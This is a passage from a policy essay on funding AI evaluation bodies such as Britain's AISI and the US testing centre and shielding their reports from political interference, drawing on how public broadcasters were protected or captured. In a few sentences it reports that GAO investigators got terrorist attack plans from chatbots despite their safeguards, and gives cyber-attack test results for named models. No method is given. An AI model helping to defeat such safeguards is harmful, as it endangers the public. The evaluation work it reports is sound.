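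A larger appropriation would help the centre run more tests, but Congress could still cancel it, as it did with CPB's. The president may also be able to block the money without Congress. In August 2025 the White House withheld $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money was due to expire, and the Supreme Court allowed this while the case continued.

AISI has far more money but is no better protected. Its funding is part of a government department's budget, so ministers can move it to the department's other work, and outsiders might not notice until the annual accounts come out.

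### A German-style settlement for AISI

Suppose Parliament made AISI a separate institute and copied the German procedure. AISI's budget is about £65 million ($85 million) a year, or £260 million over four years. The other figures here are invented to show how the steps would work.

The institute first declares what it needs for the next four years. An independent panel then checks the figures.

| Four-year cost | At today's level | Institute asks for | Panel accepts | Why the panel differs |
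|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £120m | £150m | £138m | Hiring will take longer than planned |
| Computing | £80m | £130m | £106m | The price of running each test will fall |
| Outside research | £40m | £40m | £36m | £4m is for work outside the institute's legal purpose |
| Buildings and security | £20m | £20m | £20m | No difference |
| Total | £260m | £340m | £300m | |

The panel has allowed half of the £80 million increase, much as KEF did in 2020. It has not said that the institute runs too many tests or the wrong ones. If the institute has £8 million left over from the previous period, it needs £292 million of new money, or £73 million a year.

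Ministers can then accept the figure or publish reasons for a different one. If they are cutting every public science body by 5%, they can cut this one by 5%, which would save £14.6 million. Embarrassing a company that was about to invest in Britain would not be grounds for a £30 million cut. Ministers also couldn't use the budget to end the institute's work on cyber attacks, because that would require an act of Parliament to change its purpose.

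The panel's figure should take effect automatically unless the House of Commons votes it down within, say, 60 days. Under Germany's current rule, the government could delay the increase, keeping the institute on £65 million and saving £8 million a year. Automatic approval would remove that saving. If the Commons rejected the figure, the old budget should continue, rising with inflation, until MPs agreed on a new one.

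AI can change a lot in four years. If testing in the last two years of that period took 50% more computing than the panel expected, the institute would be short by about £26 million. The panel should therefore check its forecast after two years, as KEF does, and be able to raise or lower the figure. It should also ignore savings that the institute made only because its money was late.

KEF has 16 members and oversees about €42 billion over four years. A new commission of that size would be far too large for one small institute. In Britain, a group of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission already examines the budget of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The same group could examine AISI's budget with help from two or three people who understand the cost of computing.

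Enforcement by the courts is the hardest part to copy. A British judge could order a minister to pay money required by an act, but couldn't stop Parliament from repealing the act. AISI would also have to become a legal person, since a directorate can't sue its own department.

### Making AI developers pay

A compulsory levy would charge AI companies, rather than taxpayers, for the testing of their products. Unlike a company that pays its own auditor, a company paying the levy couldn't choose who got the money or stop paying after a bad report. Britain introduced a similar levy on gambling in 2025, replacing voluntary donations for research and treatment with a charge of up to 1.1% of operators' takings from customers.

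The rate depends on what the levy covers. Raising £73 million would take about 1.5% of £5 billion in British revenue, or about 0.7% of £10 billion. Small developers should be exempt, since a few large companies build the models that most need testing. Charging a fee for each test would be a mistake, because companies could then cut the institute's funding by sending it fewer models.

The tax authority should collect the money and pay it into a separate fund, as in Finland. The institute would then have no reason to negotiate with companies over their bills.

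A levy would still make the institute depend on the industry, though less obviously. If its income rose with AI companies' sales, the institute would gain from a boom and lose money from any warning that slowed one. The panel should therefore set the budget first and then adjust the rate to raise that amount. The revenue would also come from very few companies. One with 40% of the market would pay £29 million of the £73 million, and the institute would lose that income if the company left Britain. Born and Lewis report similar worries about Spain, which funds part of its public broadcasting from levies on private broadcasters, streaming services and telecoms companies. A reserve worth a year's spending would give the government time to change the rate.

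The most serious threat to the levy comes from the United States, because most of the companies paying it would be American and Trump has treated taxes on American technology companies as attacks on American trade. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The British government could likewise cancel AISI's levy to settle a dispute about cars or steel. The Treasury should therefore fund the institute first and use the levy to reimburse itself, so that losing the levy wouldn't stop the testing.

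### An endowment nobody can take back

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a new American research institute on AI governance with an endowment, a sum it would invest so that it could fund itself from the returns. The gift would be irrevocable, so the donor couldn't influence the research by threatening to withdraw the money. The institute would be far from Washington, have about fourteen resident scholars, and cost about $12 million a year.

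Wallsten's scholars would need a $300 million endowment if they spent 4% of it each year, a common rule of thumb. A few rich donors could realistically provide that. But the scholars would study companies, incentives and institutions, which doesn't require access to AI models. A testing body costs much more. AISI would need an initial endowment of over £1.8 billion to produce £73 million a year at the same rate, and the returns might not keep up with the cost of computing. It would still need companies to let it test their models.

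Endowments have other weaknesses. A government can tax them. In 2025, the United States raised its tax on the investment income of its richest universities to as much as 8%. If the trustees choose bad leaders, nobody can withhold funding to make them reconsider. Many of the most likely donors made their money from AI, and the institute would have to sell any AI shares it received, because its own test results could affect their value.

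A small endowment alongside a public budget seems more useful. In 1998 Britain set up NESTA, an innovation body, with a £250 million endowment from the National Lottery, and later turned it into an independent charity that kept the money. The same sum today would give AISI about £10 million a year. That wouldn't pay for much testing, but it would keep the director, a few dozen evaluators and a lawyer in work if ministers cut off the rest of the funding. They could finish their current reports and take the government to court.

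## Who decides what gets published?

The White House seems to decide what the US centre may publish. AISI publishes more freely, but only because ministers let it. Public broadcasters have a safer arrangement, in which an editor decides and ministers can overrule the editor only by formal order. A similar rule for AI evaluators would let a government temporarily withhold dangerous details, but not hide that it was doing so.

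### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names one of them as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The pause was to last while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June, which gave classified cyber testing to other agencies. The reported reason was concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

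The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and no written order has become public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the pause covered or when it should end. Rivalry between offices may also have contributed to the pause. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

Members of both parties objected. The June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) pointed out that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block by 1 September. Citing press reports, he also complained that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models left out censorship and propaganda. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre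 was supposed to study both and publish its findings where appropriate.

### A pause that didn't cover Chinese models

The centre has published some research since the order, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November said it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists reports on three Chinese models since the order: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It lists none devoted to an American model since June. On 24 November the centre also released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. NIST is seeking public comments on the draft through *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

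Such reports were already rare. In 2024 the centre and AISI published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Under Trump, the centre's full reports mostly covered Chinese models, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that came out a month before the order. The centre's public output therefore appears to have changed little since the order. The order may have blocked reports on the American models the centre was testing, but nobody outside government knows whether the centre had planned any.

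NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) weakens the security argument for a blanket pause. It reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also warned that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. If the centre can safely publish this, it can probably publish something similar about an American model.

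Treating Chinese and American models differently is defensible, because anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, whereas American companies share theirs with the tester in confidence. But a tester that publishes only foreign rivals' weaknesses will look like a trade promoter, even if every report is accurate.

Some results on American models have come out by other routes. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, which often answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Scale may not be a neutral publisher.

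*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators at the Government Accountability Office got detailed attack plans despite the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The office, which published this result in November, works for Congress rather than the White House. It needed no special access because the products were already on sale, but for the same reason it couldn't warn anyone before their release.

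The government's rules for testing are secret too. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against the agencies involved. Until the framework is released, the public can't check whether it allows anyone to publish results.

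### AISI publishes by custom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results that name a leading American model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and took over a whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, AISI also published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

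AISI's trends report shows how fast AI abilities are growing but is less useful for judging whether a particular product is safe. Many of AISI's findings about particular flaws appear in the documents that companies publish with their models, so the companies choose how to describe the flaws and how prominently to present them. AISI could correct this with little extra work by publishing a page of its own findings on the day of each release.

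Because AISI has no statute, a minister could stop one of its reports as quickly as the White House stopped the centre's.

### The editor-in-chief

The BBC's director-general is its chief executive and editor-in-chief. The board approves strategy and budgets and can consider complaints after a broadcast, but the director-general is responsible for what goes on air.

The division between a board and its managers matters most when the board wants to please ministers. In July 1985 the home secretary, Leon Brittan, wrote to the BBC asking it not to show *Real Lives*, a documentary featuring Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party linked to the IRA. Brittan had the formal power to ban the film, but he didn't have to take responsibility for a ban because the BBC's board of governors watched the film before broadcast, against managers' advice, and withdrew it. Journalists went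 on strike for a day, and the BBC showed a slightly altered version in October.

Swedish law goes further by giving each programme a responsible editor and forbidding anyone to include anything in it against that editor's will. The constitution also bars public authorities from vetting programmes before broadcast.

An AI evaluation body could give its director the same final say, with the lead tester signing the conclusions. Outsiders could still check how it spends its money. Under the Framework Agreement published by the UK government, the state auditor can examine whether the BBC gives value for money but can't question the merits of an editorial judgement. Under a similar rule, an auditor could examine whether the evaluation body overpaid for computing, but not whether it was right to call a model dangerous.

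### The orders ministers can still give

Governments have kept some power over what broadcasters put out. The table compares the BBC's 2016 Agreement with section 78 of the *Australian Broadcasting Corporation Act 1983* and the related reporting rules.

| | BBC | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Order to broadcast something | Any UK minister can require an announcement | The minister can require material "in the national interest" |
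| Order not to broadcast something | The culture secretary can ban any matter or class of matter | Not allowed, unless another act expressly permits it |
| Form | In writing | By telegraph or written notice |
| Reasons | None required | To both houses of parliament within seven sitting days |
| Time limit on the order | None | None |
| Public notice | The BBC may announce the order | The ABC's annual report must list it |

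The British power is worryingly wide. It appears under the heading "Defence and emergency arrangements", but the clause on bans doesn't mention an emergency, and under the Agreement, headings are not a reliable guide to meaning. The BBC's main protection is its right to announce a ban, but it doesn't have to use that right, so nervous managers could comply without telling the public.

Australia's act is better because, except where the law expressly allows it, the ABC "is not subject to direction by or on behalf of the Government". The ABC must also report any broadcast ban a minister imposes under another law. The deadline for reporting orders under section 78 counts only days when parliament sits, so parliament might not hear of an order given just before the December break until February.

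### What open compliance looks like

In October 1988, the British government used its power to ban broadcasts, which it could do without a vote in Parliament. The home secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered the BBC and commercial broadcasters not to carry the words of anyone speaking for Sinn Féin or ten other republican and loyalist groups, or words supporting those groups.

The broadcasters obeyed the ban but told viewers about it. The Home Office had confirmed that the ban covered a speaker's voice and not a report of the words, so broadcasters hired actors to read the lines. Stephen Rea, one of the actors who voiced the Sinn Féin leader Gerry Adams, tried to speak "as clearly and neutrally as possible", according to The Journal, an Irish news site. CNN once showed a BBC interview with Adams without anyone noticing the dubbing. BBC executives could also criticise the ban in public. Tony Hall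 did so in *A gag that chokes freedom* (Hall, 1994), shortly before the government lifted the ban that September, two weeks after an IRA ceasefire. Hall later became director-general, and in 2016 he signed the Agreement that preserves the power to impose such bans.

This openness let viewers judge the ban for themselves, but it didn't stop editors from becoming cautious. The Glasgow University Media Group counted 93 television appearances by Sinn Féin in the year before the ban and 34 in the year after. The ban's vague wording made editors more cautious still. Statewatch's *Censorship* (1993) describes a 1992 discussion in which the BBC replaced some of Bernadette McAliskey's speech with subtitles. She didn't belong to Sinn Féin, but a senior editor thought her remarks might count as support for violence.

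Ireland had a stricter ban, which kept Sinn Féin's representatives off the air altogether. But from 1976 each Irish order expired after a year at most. Ministers renewed it routinely until January 1994, when a new minister let it lapse, eight months before Britain lifted its own ban. An expiry date makes it easier for a willing government to end a restriction, though it doesn't make a government reconsider one.

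### A publication rule for evaluators

The publication clause suggested for AISI's act would let the institute leave out details that would help an attacker. A fuller rule could combine Australia's duty to give reasons, Ireland's expiry date and a compulsory version of the BBC's right to announce a ban:

1. **Publication by default.** The institute publishes a report on each model by the day of its release, or within 30 days of finishing the tests if that is later. Security officials get five working days to read it first. If they don't respond, it goes out.
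2. **Written directions with reasons.** Anyone outside the institute who wants something removed needs a signed direction from a minister that identifies the passage and explains the harm. Instructions by phone have no force.
3. **A time limit.** The 30-day limit suggested for emergency directions applies to everything withheld. A committee of the legislature can extend it by at most 90 days at a time.
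4. **Public notice.** The report marks each gap and states who asked for it, the general reason and when it expires. The same goes for anything a company has had removed.
5. **Full results to the legislature.** The institute sends the complete report directly to a committee whose members can see secret material.

Working attack code and test questions should be permanent exceptions. Readers don't need the code to understand a finding, and developers could train their models on the questions. Scale withheld its DualChem questions for that reason.

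The law should also list reasons that cannot justify secrecy. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying something to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Both prohibitions should cover an evaluator's findings, because a finding might embarrass a minister or hurt the sales of a company the government favours.

In Britain the obvious choice is the Intelligence and Security Committee, but it isn't fully independent of the government. The Prime Minister nominates its members and can remove sensitive passages from its reports. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a finished report on Russian interference. He didn't release it before that December's election, and the public didn't see it until July 2020. Under the rule proposed here, secrecy would end automatically if the committee did nothing, so the committee wouldn't need the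 Prime Minister's permission to end it.

An American law would be weaker because the president has broad power to classify information. Congress could still require the centre to send its full results to the intelligence committees and to publish how many reports it withholds.

### Testing the rule on a software flaw

Suppose the institute finds that a new model can discover an unknown flaw in widely used web software and write a working attack in three of ten attempts. The institute can safely publish most of this finding, but publishing everything at once would be reckless.

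| Part of the report | When the public sees it |
|---|---|
| The model's name, its success rate and the type of attack | Immediately |
| That the institute has withheld the software's name | Immediately |
| How testers got past the model's safeguards | In outline, after the company fixes them |
| The software's name and an explanation of the flaw | 30 days after a fix is available |
| Working attack code | Never |

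The institute tells the software's maker on the day it confirms the flaw. If there is no fix after 30 days, the committee extends the secrecy by another 60 days. If the fix arrives on day 50, the institute publishes the software's name on day 80, which gives users 30 days to install the fix. Google's security team, Project Zero, similarly gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they meet the deadline, usually waits another 30 before publishing the details.

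Ministers should be able to delay publication but not the warning to the software's maker. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret so that they can use them. The NSA kept one in Microsoft Windows secret for years until it leaked. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in British hospitals. An agency with its own use for a flaw shouldn't decide alone who hears about it, yet the order of 2 June gave the NSA's director that kind of control over the new classified assessments.

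### Secrets that should last longer

The rule works less well for biology, because a biological danger can't be fixed in weeks the way a software flaw can. If a model helps a novice past one difficult step in making a biological weapon, naming the step could still be dangerous ten years later. The committee would have to keep renewing the secrecy, perhaps indefinitely. Regular renewal still has some value, because members must check each time whether a textbook or another model has made the finding public.

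Even a bare score can be sensitive, because thieves can use it to identify which model is worth stealing. A letter from Representative Latta's office argues that restricted models become targets soon after their abilities are known, and notes that unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos through an outside vendor. This is a good reason to delay publishing a score until the company has secured the model. The delay should probably be short, though, because other models catch up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated network attack, in April. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts in July, and its developer planned to let anyone download the model within days.

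Sometimes the public notice would reveal too much. If the government had withheld a biological finding about a named model, attackers would learn from the notice which model to try. The committee could then let the institute leave out the model's name and the finding's subject, and publish only the total number of withheld findings every three months. American law already lets technology companies report the national security orders they receive in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. An evaluator would have far fewer secrets, so it could give the exact number.

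## How were legally protected broadcasters captured anyway?

Governments in Hungary, Poland and Slovakia captured their public broadcasters mainly by passing new laws. Each had a parliamentary majority, which was enough to remove or get around the broadcasters' legal protections. Undoing the damage has been difficult. The next governments in Poland and Hungary both removed their predecessors' appointees, Poland's by bypassing the law and Hungary's by hurrying through a new act that ended their terms. In Lithuania, protests weakened an attempt to make the broadcaster's director easier to dismiss. A Czech plan to cut and take over broadcasters' funding is still in parliament.

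### Hungary: two-thirds of parliament and nine-year terms

Hungary's 1996 broadcasting act had two strong protections. Changing it required a two-thirds vote in parliament, and government and opposition parties each filled half of the seats that parliament controlled on the broadcasters' boards. The first protection worked only as long as no party held two-thirds of parliament. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won that majority with about 53% of the vote, and could then change the act without opposition support, including the rule that split the board seats.

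That summer parliament created a single media authority, and Orbán appointed its head for nine years. In October parliament elected the authority's five-member Media Council, also for nine years. A committee of all the parliamentary parties nominated the candidates, but each member's vote counted in proportion to their party's seats, so Fidesz chose all five.

A second act, in December, only appeared to keep the balance between parties. The new board for public broadcasting had three members from the government side and three from the opposition, but the Media Council added the chair and one more member, which made it five to three. The act also moved the broadcasters' staff and property into a fund called MTVA, and the Media Council's chair picked the fund's chief executive. The broadcasters still had their own boards, but MTVA now employed their journalists. Nearly 1,000 people lost their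 jobs in 2011.

The nine-year terms kept one party's appointees in office, and Fidesz could start a new term before the old one ended. The authority's head resigned in October 2021, about a year early and six months before an election, and the successor got a full nine-year term.

### Poland: a new council alongside the old one

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won only a simple majority in Poland's 2015 election, so it couldn't change the constitution, which provides for a National Broadcasting Council. That council chose the boards of the public broadcasters, TVP and Polish Radio. PiS kept the council but gave its power to appoint the boards to someone else.

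PiS members introduced the bill on 28 December 2015, and the lower house passed it two days later. It ended the existing boards' terms and let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss their successors at will. The president signed it on 7 January, and the next day the minister put Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, in charge of TVP.

In June 2016 a second act gave the power to a new National Media Council, whose five members serve six-year terms. The lower house elects three, and the president chooses two from opposition parties' nominees. This gave PiS a reliable majority of three to two, though it looked more balanced than a minister deciding alone. Serving politicians could also sit on the council, and some did.

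The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that parliament could not exclude the National Broadcasting Council from these appointments. The ruling removed nobody because it concerned the first act, which the second had already replaced, and the new council kept making appointments. Within days the Tribunal president's term ended and judges chosen by PiS took control of the court. By then a journalists' association had counted more than 200 journalists who had resigned or lost their jobs.

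### Slovakia: closed and reopened under another name

Slovakia's broadcaster, RTVS, had a nine-member council with staggered six-year terms, three of which ended every two years. Its director-general, Ľuboš Machaj, was due to stay until 2027. Both protections ended when parliament abolished the organisation.

In 2023 Slovakia replaced the licence fee for its public broadcaster, RTVS, with a state contribution worth 0.17% of GDP, and within months Robert Fico's new government reduced that to 0.12%. On 20 June 2024, 78 of the 150 members of parliament voted to close RTVS and open a successor, STVR, on 1 July. STVR kept the staff, buildings and channels, but the terms of RTVS's director general, Machaj, and its council ended because their posts no longer existed, so nobody had to accuse them of misconduct to remove them. The culture minister appoints four of the new council's nine members and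 parliament elects the other five, so one majority could fill every seat at once.

The European Media Freedom Act's limits on early dismissal began to apply 13 months later. A government could still argue that closing an organisation does not count as dismissing its head. An AI evaluation body's founding act should therefore require any successor that takes over most of its staff or work to keep the body's leaders until their terms end. Parliament could repeal that clause, but ministers would have to explain why the leaders should be removed.

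### Poland's repair

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland on 13 December 2023. The members of the National Media Council had terms until 2028, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto any law that removed them. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, therefore acted without new legislation. On 19 December he used the state's rights as sole shareholder to dismiss the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the state news agency. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day. Duda then vetoed about 3 billion zlotys for public media, and on 27 December Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which allowed him to appoint liquidators to run them.

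The main legal objection is that an act in force gave the power of appointment to the National Media Council, and a minister can't use general company law to override that act. The Tribunal's 2016 ruling, which the government relied on, supported the National Broadcasting Council's role in appointments, not a minister's. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticised PiS's changes, also had doubts about Sienkiewicz's method. Court officials disagreed as well. One refused to register TVP's new board in January 2024, but a court registered the liquidation later that year.

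At the end of 2025 TVP was still formally in liquidation, though broadcasting normally. Liquidation is a poor basis for independence, because a minister can replace a liquidator more easily than a director with a fixed term. The culture ministry has drafted a new law, but President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, could veto it, and the coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him.

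### Hungary since the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won enough seats to amend the constitution, so it could replace Orbán's appointees by law. Magyar had promised to suspend the public media's news until it was balanced, according to HNonline's *Tisza predloží návrh na úplnú transformáciu verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku* (2026). In mid-June Tisza presented a bill to abolish MTVA and make the news agency, MTI, independent, according to Pester Lloyd's *Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda* (2026). Parliament passed it on 23 June. The sitting managers' terms ended four days later, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026).

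The bill also created a supervisory body with equal numbers of government and opposition representatives, plus independent journalists. It put the culture minister in charge until open competitions could fill the top jobs (InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026) relays these details from Reuters). Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) criticised the speed of the bill, which Tisza introduced through an individual member of parliament, and warned that it left some old loopholes open. PiS had used the same fast route in 2015.

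The new supervisor, the Independent Public Media Authority, heard 14 applicants for chief executive and on 21 November chose Attila Kert by six votes to one. Kert had run Euronews' Hungarian bureau since 2013. Budapest Business Journal's *Attila Kert Elected to Lead Hungary’s Public Broadcaster* (2026) reports that the first vote was close and that the authority called the two leading candidates back for a second hearing. The authority's chair, Judit Bayer, said an interim team had been preparing an independent news service since July without interrupting broadcasts. According to Euronews (2026), Kert has promised to restore credibility and look into Russian influence.

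A real competition is a good start, and much better than Poland's use of liquidators. But Bayer also praised "the reborn Hungarian democracy" for renewing public media, which is uncomfortably close to praising the government she is supposed to be independent of. Nobody will know how independent the broadcaster is until its news hurts Magyar politically.

### The restoration dilemma

Rules against dismissal also protect the allies of a government that has lost power, as Labour found with the BBC's board. Removing them can look just like a capture. Fico and Magyar both passed acts that ended the terms of all sitting leaders, and a reader couldn't tell from those clauses alone which government was capturing a broadcaster and which was freeing one.

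It is hard to write a general rule for dismissing broadcasters' directors. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended that Lithuania apply new grounds for dismissal only to future directors. LRT (2026), Lithuania's public broadcaster, quoted the commission's concern about "the appearance of ad personam legislation", meaning a law aimed at one person. That is good advice for a country whose broadcaster is still independent, but in Hungary it could have left Orbán's appointees running the news for years.

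A government trying to restore a broadcaster's independence has a stronger case for replacing its leaders if a court has found their appointments unlawful and the government doesn't choose the replacements. Poland had a helpful court ruling, but a minister chose the new leaders. Hungary did better at keeping the government out of the choice, although its broadcasters first spent some months under interim leaders.

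An AI evaluation body's founding act could prepare for this. If a court found that ministers had broken the appointment rules, every appointment that depended on the breach would end after 90 days. Outside bodies named in the act would then fill the empty seats without ministers' involvement. With such a clause, the Polish Tribunal's ruling would have had consequences in 2016, and Sienkiewicz would have had less reason to improvise in 2023. The court would need to rule before the government could change the judges.

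The clause wouldn't help after a capture like Hungary's, where Fidesz changed the rules before using them. A new majority would have to pass a law ending the appointees' terms, and could show good faith by giving up its own share of the first appointments.

### Lithuania: protests that changed a law

In November 2025 Lithuania's parliament gave first approval to a bill that would make it easier to dismiss the director-general of LRT, the public broadcaster. The bill would cut the votes needed in LRT's supervisory council from eight of 12 to six, according to International IDEA's *Parliament considers legislation impacting public broadcaster* (2025). It would also let members vote in secret and remove the requirement that a dismissal serve the public interest. A separate amendment froze LRT's budget until 2029 (Advanced Television's *EBU calls on Lithuania to safeguard LRT independence*).

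LRT's staff went on strike on 9 December. Two days later parliament held another vote under an urgent procedure that ruled out an impact assessment, according to the press freedom monitor MFRR. The protests then grew. LRT (2026) reports that the larger rallies drew 10,000 to 30,000 people and that more than 143,000 people, about one in twenty Lithuanians, signed a petition. Parliament set up a cross-party working group and passed a considerably milder law on 2 June 2026.

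| | Old law | First bill | Law of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to dismiss the director | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 (7 in a later draft) | Two-thirds, or 10 of 15 |
| Members chosen by the president and parliament | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Could those members dismiss the director alone? | Yes, if all agreed | Yes, with two votes to spare | No, they would be two short |
| Ballot | Open | Secret | The council decides |

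On this count, the enlarged council will protect the director better than the old one did. Bondarev (2026), in *Amendments to Lithuanian National Radio and Television Law*, is more worried, because politicians still choose most council members, members now serve four years instead of six, and the new grounds for dismissal apply to the sitting director, Monika Garbačiauskaitė-Budrienė, despite the Venice Commission's advice.

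The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, credited the improvements to the Lithuanian public, LRT's journalists, civil society and international bodies. The EBU and LRT both wanted the protests to succeed, but the order of events supports their account. EU law probably helped by giving critics a definite standard to cite, but it hasn't stopped anything by itself, since the European Commission is still assessing the LRT law. No court has stopped anything either, although 37 members of parliament took the law to the Constitutional Court in June (LRT (2026)). In September, some asked the court to hurry because the council was about to discuss an alleged serious breach by the director (Daily Baltic's *Lawmakers ask Lithuania’s Constitutional Court to expedite LRT law case* (2026)).

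The council gave Garbačiauskaitė-Budrienė a warning instead, because LRT had not named some people who had sold it production services. Teige (2026), in *Lithuanian Broadcaster Chief Told to Retract Claim*, reports that in October the council kept the warning but did not find serious misconduct. On 1 December its chair asked her to retract a claim that the council had tried to use its new power to dismiss her, which the council denies. She still has her job, but a director in this position has good reason to consider how the council will react before she speaks, and perhaps before her journalists publish.

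### The Czech Republic: funding first

Czech broadcasters' leaders are hard to replace. The Senate picks a third of each council that appoints them, and two-thirds of a council must agree to dismiss a director, according to the German broadcaster DW. This may be why Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's coalition is changing the broadcasters' funding instead, although its programme also included ending the licence fee.

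The Czech government wants to replace the licence fee with money from the state budget from January 2027, which would cut funding by about 15% (Reuters' *Czech government's media revamp sparks criticism over independence* (2026)). Czech Television would get 5.74 billion crowns a year, rising with inflation (Radio Prague International's *Funding shake-up sparks political storm over Czech public media*). That rise protects the broadcaster only if later governments leave it alone. Slovakia had fixed its contribution as a share of GDP, which would also have grown over time, but the next government cut it almost at once. Broadcasters and press groups objected that the Czech plan had no safeguards for independence and that ministers hadn't consulted the broadcasters (EBU's *Concerns over Czech Government's plan to abolish the licence fee* (2026)).

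Opposition has been at least as large as in Lithuania. More than 200,000 people rallied against the government in March, partly over the media plan (BSS's *Czech govt draws ire with public media financing plan* (2026)). The coalition still pushed the bill through its first reading at 4 a.m. on 24 October. It had fixed the time of the vote in advance, so dozens of opposition members never got to speak (MediaGuru's *Vládní koalice protlačila ve Sněmovně v prvním čtení zrušení poplatků*). Staff of both broadcasters held a one-day strike on 3 November, and the television news channel showed a dark newsroom (EconoTimes' *Czech Broadcasters Strike Over Plan to Shift Funding to State Budget* (2026)).

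So far, opponents have only delayed the bill. A committee paused it and left it open to amendments until 10 December, according to Domácí Politika's *Zrušení poplatků za ČT a ČRo zamrzlo ve výboru* (2026). The Senate, which opposes the plan, can take 30 days to consider a bill, so a January start now looks unlikely. President Petr Pavel has asked for guarantees of independence, but the coalition has enough votes to override a veto (Domácí Politika's *Noční hlasování o poplatcích budí podle Pavla pochyby o záměrech vlády* (2026)). Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether the night vote gives opponents grounds to go to court (MediaGuru's *Právníci*).

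Protest therefore seems to work best when politicians are already divided or unsure and still have time to rewrite the bill. Lithuania's bill took six months to go from first vote to final law, while PiS gave its opponents about ten days, most of them over the new year holiday.

### Early signs that an observer could monitor

The captures followed a similar order. Politicians accused the broadcaster of bias or waste, then hurried through a law that ended its leaders' terms and gave the politicians control over who replaced them. Large numbers of journalists left and the news changed only after that. Someone who watches only what a body publishes will therefore notice its capture late. The table lists signs of capture to record at an AI evaluation body, with an innocent explanation for each.

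| Sign at a broadcaster | What to record at an AI evaluation body | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian politicians cited an audit when they proposed easier dismissal | Whether the auditors recommended the change that ministers propose | The body is badly run |
| PiS passed its first act through the lower house in two days | Days between a proposal and the decision, and whether staff saw a draft | A real emergency |
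| Lithuania applied new dismissal rules to the sitting director | Whether a change takes effect before the director's term ends | The director has done something wrong |
| Slovakia closed its broadcaster and reopened it | Whether the leaders lose their posts while staff and work carry over | A merger that saves money |
| Hungary moved journalists to a separate fund | Who employs the testers and controls their computers | Shared services |
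| Journalists left TVP after Kurski arrived | Senior testers who leave within six months of a new director | Better pay at AI companies |

The first row needs care because a public body can be both badly run and under attack. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How to reform a public broadcaster without capturing it* (2026) accepts that LRT's audit raised real questions about management and public money. But LRT reports that the auditors recommended administrative changes, not stricter control over editors or managers. The difference between the auditors' recommendations and the politicians' proposals was a better warning of capture than the audit itself.

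The second and third signs would also have appeared during Hungary's restoration in 2026, so one sign is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of capture. Several signs within a few months, all benefiting the same minister, would be much more worrying.

Changes in an evaluator's findings are harder to interpret because it publishes so few reports. Suppose 40% of its reports on American models used to describe a serious flaw. If nothing had changed, the chance of three reports in a row without one would be 0.6³, or about 22%, so such a run would be no reason for alarm. The chance of ten in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, which would deserve an explanation, though the models might have become safer. By then, a captured body could have been publishing lenient reports for a year or more.

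Observers can see delays sooner. They could record how many days after a model's release the evaluator publishes its report, and whether reports on companies the government favours take longer. A university or a parliamentary library could keep this record cheaply. It should start while relations are still good, because observers need to know what is normal to notice a sudden change.

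## Where does the comparison with broadcasters fail?

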